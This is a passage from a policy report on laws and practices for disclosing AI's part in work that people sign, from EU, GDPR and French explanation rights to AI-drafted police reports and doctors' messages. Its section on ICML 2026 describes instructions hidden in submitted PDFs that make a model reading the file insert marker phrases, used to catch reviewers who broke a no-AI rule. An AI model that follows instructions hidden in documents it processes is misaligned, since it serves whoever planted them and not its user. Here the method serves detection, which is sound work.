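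According to her guide, claiming the exemption "removes the obligation but transfers liability", while labelling the text leaves liability with the AI system. The claim about labelled text is doubtful, because Article 50 governs only disclosure. A publisher that prints a defamatory article under an "AI" label would presumably still be liable for it under ordinary law. If so, the publisher gives up little by claiming the exemption, and avoids a label that may reduce readers' trust.

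The strongest case for the exemption therefore concerns who is responsible for a text, while the objection concerns who contributed what to it. Lawmakers could address both. A publisher could accept full responsibility and also add a line such as "AI drafted this article from a police statement, and an editor checked it". The exemption permits such a line but gives publishers no reason to write it.

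The provider's watermark is a partial safeguard, because the exemption does not remove the duty in Article 50(2). But as the calculation above shows, the watermark becomes harder to detect the more the editor rewrites the text, and ordinary readers may not have access to the detector.

### How four other places treat mixed work

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible labels for many kinds of content and hidden labels in the metadata. The notice a platform must add depends on how certain it is that AI generated the content, not on how much of the content AI made. The platform must describe content as AI-generated if the metadata show that it is, as possibly AI-generated if only the user has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if the only evidence is other traces of generation. So the photograph with the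 missing officer could get the same notice as a wholly invented scene.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to indicate that its output is AI-generated. If sound, images or video are hard to distinguish from reality, people must be able to recognise the notice clearly. For art and other creative work, the company may give the notice in a way that does not spoil people's enjoyment. The Act has no separate category for work that a person and an AI made together.

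India's rules classify an edit by its effect. Under amendments to its Information Technology Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, "synthetically generated information" includes computer-altered material that appears real and shows a person or event in a way viewers would likely take as genuine. The definition excludes routine, good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, as long as it does not materially change the meaning. Removing one of two officers from a photo probably would change it. This test suits mixed human-AI work better than measuring AI's share, since a small edit can reverse what a picture appears to show. But it leaves a difficult judgement to platforms, which must ask users to declare synthetic material and check their declarations.

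California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, covers images, video and audio from generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users, but not text. Providers must include a hidden disclosure in the content with their name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The same rule applies whether the system created or altered the content, and the Act does not require a description of the change. From 2027, large platforms must let users see available provenance data showing that AI generated or "substantially altered" the content, and must not knowingly strip such data.

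### What platforms keep and show

Platforms decide whether most of these marks reach anyone. The EU Code only encourages signatories that run platforms or search engines to preserve metadata. AI providers that sign must preserve existing metadata in material that users feed into their systems, as far as technically feasible. They must also design marks to withstand compression, cropping and screenshots, which in practice makes the watermark more important than the signed record of the content's history.

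Tests from 2025 suggest that platforms lost or ignored most marks. That October, *The Washington Post* made a video with OpenAI's Sora, which attaches Content Credentials, and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where many people would miss it. In a larger audit, Indicator, a publication about online deception, published 516 AI-generated posts across Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled about 30%.

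*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38% had adequate machine-readable marking. The study predates the EU duties, so it shows what companies did without a legal requirement. Marking may have improved since August 2026.

The tests also used content that AI had generated, which is easier to label than photographs edited with AI. In 2024 Meta put a "Made with AI" label on pictures whose metadata indicated AI use, and photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs after minor retouching. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and later moved the notice into a menu for content that AI had only edited. Viewers of the woman's photograph would then have had to open the menu to learn that AI had been used.

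## The right to be told the AI's role in a decision

A rejected job applicant who wants to know how the employer reached the decision has to ask, and a law has to oblige the employer to answer. Marks and labels on content do not give the applicant this information. Article 86 of the EU AI Act contains a right to an answer, and EU data protection law contains an older one. France, the UK and California have their own rules.

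### What Article 86 covers

The amendments of July 2026 did not change Article 86, and Holistic AI's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces its text. Anyone subject to a qualifying decision may ask the deployer for an explanation. In the hiring example, the deployer is the employer. The provider, which built the ranking software, knows far more about how it works, but Mahale points out that it owes the applicant nothing under this article. An employer that can't explain the tool has to get the information from the provider, usually through their contract.

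The decision has to meet three conditions:

- The deployer took it on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The list includes systems for hiring, credit scoring, education, public benefits, policing and border control. Article 86 leaves out one listed category, critical infrastructure.
- It has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
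- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The third condition depends on the person's own view, a test Mahale calls "unusually claimant-friendly". The second condition doesn't depend on that view, but losing a chance at a job would probably meet it. The preamble to the EU's data protection law lists online recruitment and the refusal of online credit as examples of significant effects.

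Many joint decisions fall outside Article 86. Surgical robots and automated cars are not on the Annex III list, so patients and crash victims cannot use the article to learn what the machine did.

The first condition is also open to interpretation. Article 86 requires only that the decision be "on the basis of" the output, but recital 171 in the Act's preamble describes decisions based "mainly" on it. Recitals are not binding as articles are, but courts use them to interpret the law. The software alone eliminated the applicant ranked 300th out of 500, so either wording covers that rejection. The recruiter read the CV of the applicant ranked 12th before rejecting them, so an employer could argue that this decision was mainly the recruiter's.

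A deployer who has to answer under Article 86 must explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure", meaning the step at which the output came in and what people then did with it. The deployer must also explain the main elements of the decision, such as the criteria that counted against the applicant. An employer does not satisfy Article 86 by giving reasons without mentioning software, as employers often do, or by mentioning software without giving reasons, as some now do.

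Lawyers disagree about whether the deployer must also explain how the software arrived at its output. Mahale thinks not, because the text names the role and the decision but not the system's processing. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from BEUC, the main European consumer organisation, reads the text as requiring an explanation of the system's purpose, the personal data it used, and how it used them to reach the outcome, because otherwise people could not recognise a violation of their rights. Mahale's reading fits the wording better. The disagreement matters less for the 300th applicant, though, since the employer can hardly describe the main elements of that rejection without saying what the score was based on.

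Enforcement is weak. Article 86 sets no deadline for a reply. The Act also sets no maximum fine for breaching the article, so for most deployers the penalty depends on national law. The applicant can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, but the authority does not have to resolve the individual case. BEUC wants EU guidelines to require a reasoned refusal within a short, fixed time when a deployer thinks it owes no explanation. Consumer organisations gained a stronger means of enforcement in July 2026, when they became able to bring collective actions under the AI Act.

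### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026. That is the Act's general start date under Article 113, and Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, is not among the exceptions in the amended text shown in Holistic AI's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*. The logging and documentation duties in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, apply to hiring and credit systems only from 2 December 2027. Mahale concludes that for about sixteen months people have a right to an explanation while nobody has a duty to keep the record that could support one.

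The delay also affects whether people know that they can ask. Article 26(11), which is also in Chapter III, will oblige deployers to tell people that they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Until December 2027, the AI Act therefore gives applicants a right to ask about software but does not oblige employers to disclose that they use any.

There are two objections to Mahale's reading, both based on the text of the Act. The first is that the delay also covers the rules on classification. Article 6, which makes the systems listed in Annex III high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III. If no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, Article 86 has nothing to apply to until then. In Mahale's favour, Article 86 identifies the systems by pointing to Annex III, which lawmakers did not postpone, and they could easily have postponed Article 86 when they rewrote the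 timetable. But listed systems are not always high-risk. Article 6 exempts those that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task, unless they profile people. A ranking tool does profile people, so it would be high-risk under these rules, but the rules do not apply yet.

The other objection seems stronger. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, also rewrote Article 111(2), the exemption that lets an unchanged older tool stay on the market without new obligations. Under the new wording, "this Regulation shall apply" to the operators of such systems, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly after the deadline, so the exemption is not limited to the logging duties. Every hiring tool in use in December 2026 was on the market before December 2027. On a literal reading, Article 86 therefore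 covers none of them now, and a tool whose design stays the same may remain outside it for years.

Someone defending Mahale's reading could reply that the exception is meant to keep existing products on sale without new requirements or certification, according to recital 39. Explaining a decision requires no redesign, and the duty to explain it falls on the employer, not the manufacturer. A court might accept this argument, but it would have to read "this Regulation" to mean only part of the Regulation.

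Published legal advice does little to resolve the question. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for all remaining provisions that the amendments did not delay, which fits Mahale's view. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* likewise ties the delay to the requirements in Sections 1 to 3. On the other side, *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the postponed provisions as those defining the legal framework for high-risk systems. Mayer Brown (2026) also reads the exception for existing systems as limiting when the Act as a whole applies. None of these sources addresses Article 86 specifically. Neither A&O Shearman nor Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* mentions the article, although Cooley lists what has not changed. An employer following either firm's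 checklist would have no process for answering a request under it.

Article 86 is therefore formally in force, but an applicant probably could not enforce it against an existing hiring tool before December 2027. The European Commission and the EU's data protection authorities are preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act fits with data protection law. According to IAPP's *A view from Brussels* in June 2026, a draft was expected soon and a final version was possible by the end of the year. Meanwhile, an applicant can cite Article 86 in a letter, but data protection law is the better basis for the request.

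### What data protection law already gives

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It takes priority over Article 86 of the AI Act, which applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain a copy of the personal data that an organisation holds about them, normally within a month. The right applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. The EU Court of Justice has interpreted personal data broadly, holding in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's exam paper are the candidate's personal data. A recruiter's note about an applicant and a score both look very similar to those comments.

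In *Pankki S* (2023), a bank customer wanted to know which employees had looked at his data. The Court held that he was entitled to know when and why they had looked, but generally not their names, unless he needed the names to exercise his rights. By the same reasoning, the applicant ranked 12th could learn when a recruiter opened their file, but probably not who the recruiter was. Article 15 covers only data the employer has stored, so the applicant could not learn this if the employer kept no log.

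Article 22 of the GDPR forbids decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. When a decision is allowed for a contract or by consent, the person can still demand human intervention, state their view and contest the outcome. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

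For years scholars argued over whether this gave people a right to an explanation of an individual decision or only to general information about the system. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes the disagreement and notes that the GDPR mentions explanation explicitly only in a recital. In February 2025 the Court largely settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her too risky. When she asked the credit agency why, it cited trade secrets.

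The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives a genuine right to an explanation. The organisation must describe in intelligible terms the "procedure and principles" (the judgment's words, quoted by BEUC) by which it actually used the person's data to reach the result. Neither a formula nor a description of every step in the calculation is enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. An organisation that invokes trade secrets must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides what the person may see.

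Telling people what changes would reverse a decision can still mislead them. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives an invented example, based on a German credit dataset, in which software refuses a loan because the applicant has no savings. It advises the applicant to save 100 Deutschmarks and reapply. The advice fails if the applicant also takes the seemingly harmless step of opening a current account, and it may fail after other changes, such as a new job. The paper proposes a card that states the conditions under which the advice holds. The card in the example explains the score well, but it covers only the software. If a loan officer had also reviewed the file and agreed, the card would need another sentence to tell the applicant so.

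### When a score is itself the decision

The special rules seem to exclude any decision that a person signs. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a reissue of an older study, states the traditional view that Article 22 does not apply when a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation, unless the employee rubber-stamps it.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice complicated this view in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, had given a bank a score predicting whether a loan applicant would repay, and the bank refused her the loan. SCHUFA told the applicant her score and roughly how such scores worked, but withheld the factors and their weights. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

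The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It reasoned that people would otherwise be left without an explanation of the score, because the bank responsible for the decision could not explain it, and the agency that could explain it would not be responsible for any decision.

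The Court set no threshold for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led the bank to refuse a consumer loan. The override rate is therefore relevant evidence if it measures how often the bank approves applicants with low scores. An average over all applicants could hide that frequency.

In *SCHUFA* the score and the refusal came from different organisations, but the ruling can also matter within a single organisation. Two weeks later Austria's Supreme Administrative Court considered software that the public employment service used to sort job-seekers by their job prospects. Counsellors made the final decision, but the court held that the score could still be an automated decision if it was decisive in assigning a job-seeker to a group.

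The rejection of the applicant ranked 300th is an automated decision even without the *SCHUFA* ruling, because no person took part. The employer would have to justify it under one of the exceptions, probably the one for decisions necessary for entering into a contract. Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities accept this argument for an employer with tens of thousands of applications. With 500 applications the argument is much weaker, since a recruiter could read them all in a few weeks.

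For the applicant ranked 12th, the test is whether the recruiter drew strongly on the rank. Comparing the ranking with the list of people invited would largely answer this. If the five people invited were those ranked first to fifth, and the same thing had happened in previous rounds, the rank looks decisive. If they were spread across the top 50, the recruiter was probably making the choice.

Article 22 may change. The Commission's proposed amendments to the GDPR included changes to the article's structure, but in March 2026 EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reported in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' draft appeared to have removed those changes.

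### France's rule on the algorithm's contribution

French law comes closest to giving affected people a direct answer about contribution. It covers only public administrations, but it does not require the decision to be fully automated. Under Article L311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration, an administration that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must state this in the decision. The person can then ask for more. Article R311-3-1-2, in force since September 2017, lists what the administration must provide, in an intelligible form:

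- the degree and mode of the algorithm's contribution to the decision;
- the data it processed and their sources;
- the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to the person's situation;
- the operations the algorithm carried out.

A French town hall that ranked job applicants by software would presumably have to tell the applicant in 12th place that the ranking decided who reached the recruiter, and that the recruiter saw it when choosing. The rule does not define "degree" or require a percentage. The natural reading seems to be that it requires a description of the steps, which is also more useful because single percentages are misleading. Administrations may withhold legally protected secrets.

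Since July 2020, a decision made entirely by algorithm has been void if the administration failed to mention the algorithm. A joint decision is not automatically void for the same omission, although people are least likely to suspect an algorithm's involvement in decisions of this kind.

The best-known test of the rule is university admission in France. Students apply through a national platform, Parcoursup, and many university departments use software to produce a first ranking that a committee then discusses. When parliament set up the system in 2018, it partly exempted the departments from the rule to protect the secrecy of the committees' deliberations. Rejected candidates can ask for the criteria and the academic reasons for the decision, but not what part the software played in their own case. In April 2020 the Constitutional Council upheld the exemption, on condition that universities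 publish their criteria after each admission round and state to what extent they used algorithms. Candidates can therefore learn how a department generally used software, but not whether a committee member ever discussed their file.

Evidence from other administrations also suggests that a precise legal right has not made it routine to tell people the AI's role in a decision. In a November 2024 report on algorithms in public services, France's rights ombudsman, the Défenseur des droits, criticised gaps in transparency and found that the human involvement on which people's safeguards depend was sometimes insufficient or missing.

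### The UK and California

The UK replaced Article 22 of its version of the GDPR in February 2026, when the main data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 took effect. Organisations may now make solely automated decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, unless they use sensitive data such as health records. They must inform people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. When an organisation judges whether a person was meaningfully involved, it must consider how far it reached the decision through profiling.

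Rules from California's privacy regulator took effect in January 2026, but businesses already using automated decision-making technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply mainly to larger companies and cover significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and healthcare. A business must notify people before it uses the technology and, on request, explain the technology's purpose, its logic and the outcome for the person asking. People can also opt out, with exceptions that include some hiring decisions.

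The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision. California defines human involvement in more detail than the UK does. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. If the recruiter meets all three conditions, the rules do not apply, and the applicant ranked 12th has no right under them to learn that the software was used.

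| Rule | Does it cover a decision that a person really makes with AI's help? | What the affected person can learn | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally in force, but doubtful for existing systems |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Stored data: yes. Explanation of the logic: only if the score was decisive | Their data, and the procedure and principles behind an automated result | In force |
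| France, public bodies | Yes | The degree and mode of the algorithm's contribution, data, weights and operations | In force, with gaps in compliance |
| UK, solely automated decisions | No | Information about the decision, with a right to human intervention | In force since February |
| California | No | The purpose, the logic and the outcome | Binding on existing users from 1 January |

In the UK and California, then, an employer can avoid the special duties by adding a person who makes a real contribution to the process. But by claiming that a recruiter made such a contribution, the employer can withhold the information an applicant would need to challenge that claim. Article 86 and the French rule avoid this problem because they let affected people ask about the AI's role.

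California is stricter than the EU about keeping evidence. Under separate employment rules in force since October 2025, employers must keep data from automated hiring systems for at least four years. The EU's logging duty, once it starts, will require logs to be kept for six months.

### Two model answers

Suppose both applicants write to the employer in December 2026, and the employer decides to tell them what role the AI played and the main elements of each decision. Like many employers, it kept the full ranking, the software's settings, the recruiter's final notes and its emails, but no time-stamped log of the recruiter's actions. The scores and wording below are invented.

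Answer to the applicant ranked 300th:

| Sentence | Can the employer prove it today? |
|---|---|
| "Software scored your application 41 out of 100 and ranked it 300th of 500." | Yes, from the saved ranking |
| "Our HR manager had set the software to pass only the first 50 applications to a recruiter." | Yes, from the settings, if the software also stores the date of each change |
| "The score was based on your work experience, your qualifications and your written answers. You lost most points on experience." | In part. The employer can show the subscores, but only the provider can show how the software calculated them |
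| "Nobody read your application before we rejected it." | Not fully. The settings make it very likely, but only a record of who opened each file would confirm it |
| "You can ask for a person to assess your application now." | This is an offer, so the employer has to be able to honour it |

Answer to the applicant ranked 12th:

| Sentence | Can the employer prove it today? |
|---|---|
| "Software scored your application 81 out of 100 and ranked it 12th of 500, so it went to a recruiter." | Yes, from the saved ranking |
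| "The recruiter saw the rank and a software-written summary before opening your CV." | No. This needs time-stamped entries |
| "The summary wrongly gave you no management experience. The recruiter corrected this to three years, but the software did not recalculate your rank." | Only if the system kept the old value as well as the new one |
| "The recruiter rejected you because other candidates had more management experience." | In part. The employer can prove that the recruiter entered this reason, but not that it was the real one |
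| "The rank did not influence the recruiter." | No. Even a full log could not show this, so the employer should leave it out |

The employer can prove most of what it tells the 300th applicant, because software and fixed settings produced the result. Its answer to the 12th applicant depends mostly on what the recruiter saw and did, which the employer did not log.

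## Documents an AI drafts and a person signs

The rejection of the applicant ranked 12th has a recruiter's name on it, and an employer might offer that name as proof that a person made the decision. But a signature or a logged approval shows only who accepted responsibility for a document, and when. It does not show who chose the words, whether the signatory read them, or whether they knew enough to notice a mistake. Readers could usually take all of this for granted when people wrote their own documents, but police officers, doctors and scientists now sign text that a model drafted.

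### How Draft One writes a police report

Early in a US criminal case, a judge may have little to go on except the arresting officer's written account. Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, sells a program called Draft One that writes the first version of that account. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The officer stops recording, and the software uploads and transcribes the camera's audio. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft.
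2. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length of between about 200 and 800 words.
3. The software reads the transcript and suggests details to add. The officer can type or dictate them.
4. The model writes the narrative, leaving bracketed gaps where the recording lacked information. By default it writes in the first person, as if the officer were speaking.
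5. The officer edits the text and types their name under a statement. The standard wording ends by saying that the officer is willing to testify to the report's accuracy.

The model works from the speech, not the video, so it can misdescribe a scene that would be clear to anyone watching. When police in Heber City, Utah, tried out report-writing software, it produced a draft in which an officer turned into a frog, because the microphone had picked up a Disney film playing in the background.

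Axon offers police departments several settings meant to make officers read their drafts. The software can insert absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels, and withhold the text until the officer deletes them. It can also require the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. Neither setting does much to test whether the officer read the draft carefully, because an officer can spot absurd sentences by skimming, and moving words around counts as changing them. Officers can also copy up to half of a draft, in pieces of 250 characters, before the software prompts them to sign anything.

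### What happens to the draft

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group that opposes AI-written police reports, investigated Axon's Draft One in July 2025 using public records and Axon's manuals. Its main finding was that the AI's draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, so nobody could later tell which sentences the AI had written. An Axon product manager had said at a public discussion that this was deliberate, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon employee compared Draft One to a word processor, whose users don't have to keep every draft either. EFF replied that a word processor records one person's thinking, whereas a Draft One report combines the officer's work with the AI's, and that losing the draft would let a dishonest officer blame the software.

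EFF also found that departments could struggle even to list their AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, said they could not. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida could find more than 3,000 from about four months because each one ended with a disclosure that staff could search for.

In reply to an inquiry about Draft One, Axon said its safeguards make AI use "visible at every stage". That is a fair description of the log, which records each request for a draft and each signature. It also shows when an officer who is blocked from drafting a report on one type of incident enters another type and tries again. But the log records the use of the software and not the text, so it could not resolve EFF's main complaint. Axon has since changed the product, and the 2026 guide describes a department-wide usage report and an option to keep the original draft.

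### California's SB 524

The change followed a California law, Senate Bill 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's public defenders sponsored it, according to the California Legislature, and police organisations opposed it. EFF calls California the second state to pass such a law, after Utah. AGORA's *California SB 524* reproduces the text, which has three main parts:

- **Disclosure.** The report must name every AI program used and state, "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must also sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that the facts in it are true.
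- **First draft.** The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report.
- **Audit trail.** For the same period, the department must keep a record of who used the AI and which video or audio went into the draft.

The president of a police officers' association told KVPR (2025), a Californian radio station, that an earlier version of the law would also have made departments keep every interim draft. He called the final law an improvement.

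The Act does not give a defendant a right to see the draft. Defence lawyers must rely on the ordinary rules on evidence, which require Californian prosecutors to hand over relevant statements by their witnesses and anything that tends to clear the defendant. Under the Act, a draft is not an officer's statement. This is reasonable, since the officer did not write it, but it gives prosecutors an argument for not handing it over automatically. A draft that contradicts the final report in the defendant's favour would presumably still qualify as evidence that tends to clear the defendant.

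Suppose a report says that a man stepped towards the officer with his fist raised. If the first draft has only a bracketed gap there, the defence learns that the officer added the detail and can ask about it in court. If the first draft already contains the sentence but nobody said anything like it on the recording, either the officer dictated it before the draft existed or the model invented it. Draft One does not store what officers dictate or type at that stage, and its log shows only that they did so. The Act defines a first draft as text "produced solely by artificial intelligence", which does not quite describe a draft that contains the officer's own notes.

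The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, points out that outsiders know little about which models Axon uses or what instructions it gives them. The Act does not require the audit trail to include either.

In California, whether the AI draft of a police report about a defendant still exists depends on the police department. Axon's option to save drafts is off by default, so that departments can update their policies before turning it on. A second setting deletes each draft along with the recording it came from. According to the guide, departments should not use this setting if they must keep reports for longer than recordings. The Act sets no penalty for a department that fails to keep a draft as required, and it has no rule on what a court should do when a draft is missing.

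The law also has not settled whether police departments want the software. In the law's first year, San Diego's police department prohibited AI-written reports and then, on 31 July, asked companies for information about programs that could write them (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). The department wants officers to keep control over the "content and structure" of their reports.

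### Two hearings in Arizona

A judge in Arizona released a man suspected of driving under the influence after reading a police report that disclosed the use of AI, but nobody could see what the AI had done. A state trooper had arrested the man in Phoenix on 29 October 2026, alleging that he was doing over 100 miles per hour, smelled of alcohol and had open containers in the car. The trooper's statement ended by saying that an AI tool called Truleo had helped to generate it and that its content reflected "the officer's own observations and recollections" (Henderson (2026), *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*).

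Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner, released the driver. He said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether an AI had written the allegations, in whole or in part, and so could not find probable cause, the reasonable grounds a court needs to hold someone. *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he left prosecutors free to bring the case back. Raul Garcia, who represents the trooper's department, answered that the trooper remains the author and must check the draft against camera footage, and that a supervisor reviews it. These are rules for troopers, and nothing before the court showed that this trooper had followed them.

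The second case was less clear-cut. Gilbert police arrested a woman on 12 November after a family dispute, and the officer's report carried Draft One's standard acknowledgement. Fenzel found no probable cause for the most serious charge, but mainly because, according to the narrative, she had made no specific threats and had not moved towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for two lesser charges. He also said the evidence had limited weight because the report gave little information about the "extent of usage and contribution" of AI, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026).

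The county's prosecutors had already emailed police departments a suggested disclosure, while admitting that they did not know what judges expected. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) also reported the email. According to the template, the officer used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for things like grammar and organisation, and all the facts came from the officer's own investigation. That may be true of an officer who pasted in finished notes for polishing, but it would be false for one who used Draft One in the normal way, because the model then selects which parts of the recording go into the narrative. A judge can't learn which of these happened from a standard text that every officer pastes in.

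California's disclosure sentence would not have satisfied Fenzel either, since "fully or in part" doesn't specify how much of the report AI wrote. The stored first draft might have, if the court could get it in time for a first hearing. Arizona's officers have a reason not to disclose their use of AI, because a trooper who used Truleo and left out the disclosure would probably have had an ordinary hearing. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, avoided the question of how much AI wrote by refusing all AI-assisted narratives, but this also depends on officers admitting that they used AI.

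### A message from the doctor

California treats a doctor's review differently from a police officer's. Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a clinic, hospital or doctor's office uses generative AI to write to patients about their health. The message must say that AI generated it and explain how to reach a human. In a letter or email, the notice goes at the beginning, and in an online chat it stays on the screen throughout. Appointment reminders and bills do not need the notice.

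None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. A doctor's review therefore removes the duty to disclose, much as editorial review does for news text under the EU's labelling rules, but an officer's signature does not. The difference has some justification, because a patient can write back to the doctor and both want the advice to be right, whereas the officer and the defendant may be on opposite sides of a trial. A notice on every message might also make patients distrust sound advice.

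AB 3030 does not define what counts as a review or require the clinic to keep evidence of one. A patient who gets a message without an AI notice can't tell whether the doctor wrote it, corrected an AI's draft or just clicked "send".

Biro and colleagues (2025, *npj Digital Medicine*) tested how well doctors catch mistakes in such drafts. They gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error, and seven to nine sent it unchanged. Under AB 3030, all those messages could have gone to patients without a notice if the doctors had read them.

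A simulation may make doctors less careful, because no patient is waiting. In a 2024 study of real messages at UC San Diego Health, doctors with access to AI drafts spent about 22% longer reading and no less time replying. Even a doctor who reads the draft may miss a plausible error in it, particularly when the draft omits a fact that is in the patient's file.

### Peer review at ICML 2026

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to regulate how its reviewers formed their judgements through a 2026 policy with two tracks. The strict track banned reviewers from using language models. The permissive track let them use a model to understand a paper and polish their own wording, but not to find the paper's strengths and weaknesses or write the review.

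To check compliance on the strict track, the organisers hid instructions in the submitted PDFs for a model to include two particular phrases in its review. Reviewers would not see the instructions, but a model given the file would. The organisers drew the phrases at random for each paper from a very large list, so a review containing both almost certainly came from a model. In March 2026 they reported finding 795 such reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed to the strict rule. ICML requires many authors to review other people's papers, and it rejected 497 submissions, about 2% of the total, because a reviewer linked to them had broken the rule, so those reviewers' co-authors lost their submissions too.

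The method gives few false alarms but misses many reviewers who use a model. It catches those who give it the whole file and paste in the answer, but not those who retype a paragraph or rewrite the output. ICML said it was judging only the broken promise, not the quality of the reviews. Ye sees this as the episode's main limitation, because detecting that a model was used does not show which parts of a review the reviewer delegated or whether they could defend them. A strict-track reviewer who used a model would have broken the rule even after checking every objection and agreeing with it, while a permissive-track reviewer could submit a polished review they did not understand and attract no attention.

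The permissive rule comes closer to what matters to a researcher whose paper is under review, which is whether a competent person assessed the work. It is also much harder to enforce, because the signed review looks the same whether or not that happened.

### How closely people review

The best-known figure on superficial review comes from the US health insurer Cigna and predates today's language models. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had signed refusals in batches after software flagged claims whose diagnosis did not match a list of accepted treatments. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, saying that the tool only matched codes, was not AI, and affected payment after treatment, not the treatment itself. Each refusal carried a doctor's approval, but patients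 could not have learned from the letter how long the doctor had spent on it.

Low override rates suggest the same thing, although they can also mean that the software is good. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in 100. The digital rights group Panoptykon, which studied the system, attributed this partly to lack of time and to clerks' fear of having to justify changes to their superiors. Under the EU Court's *SCHUFA* ruling, a score that staff so rarely change could itself count as the decision.

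Experiments can separate good software from inattentive people, because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. Three recent ones used quite different tasks:

- Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose with a language model's advice. All had received training in the use of AI. Doctors who got sound advice throughout scored about 85%. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored about 73%.
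- Wilson and colleagues (2025), at the University of Washington, had 528 people choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI that favoured one race. Without biased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally often. With severely biased advice, they followed it in up to about 90% of cases.
- Shaw and Nave (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, let people consult an AI on reasoning puzzles. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong, compared with people who had no AI. Paying for correct answers and giving feedback reduced the problem but did not remove it.

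The participants in the second and third studies were mostly not professionals and risked nothing by being wrong, so the figures probably do not apply directly to a recruiter or an officer. However, training did not protect the doctors in the first study. In all three studies, people sometimes improved on the AI, so a human check is worth something, but it is much weaker than the signature suggests.

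When reviewers do override the software, their changes can undermine the goal it was chosen to serve. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider an employment service whose managers choose an algorithm to serve a social goal, while counsellors make the final decisions. If counsellors are free to change every recommendation, the managers have no control over the result. Even when counsellors can change only a small share, the managers may pick the wrong algorithm if they ignore what counsellors will do. An override rate of 3% can therefore matter a great deal if all the overrides affect one group of job-seekers. Tschiatschek and colleagues add that much of the research on such systems never specifies whether the human can change the outcome.

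### Who takes the blame

A person whose check was weak can still be blamed when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" by analogy with the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when a complex automated system has an accident, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

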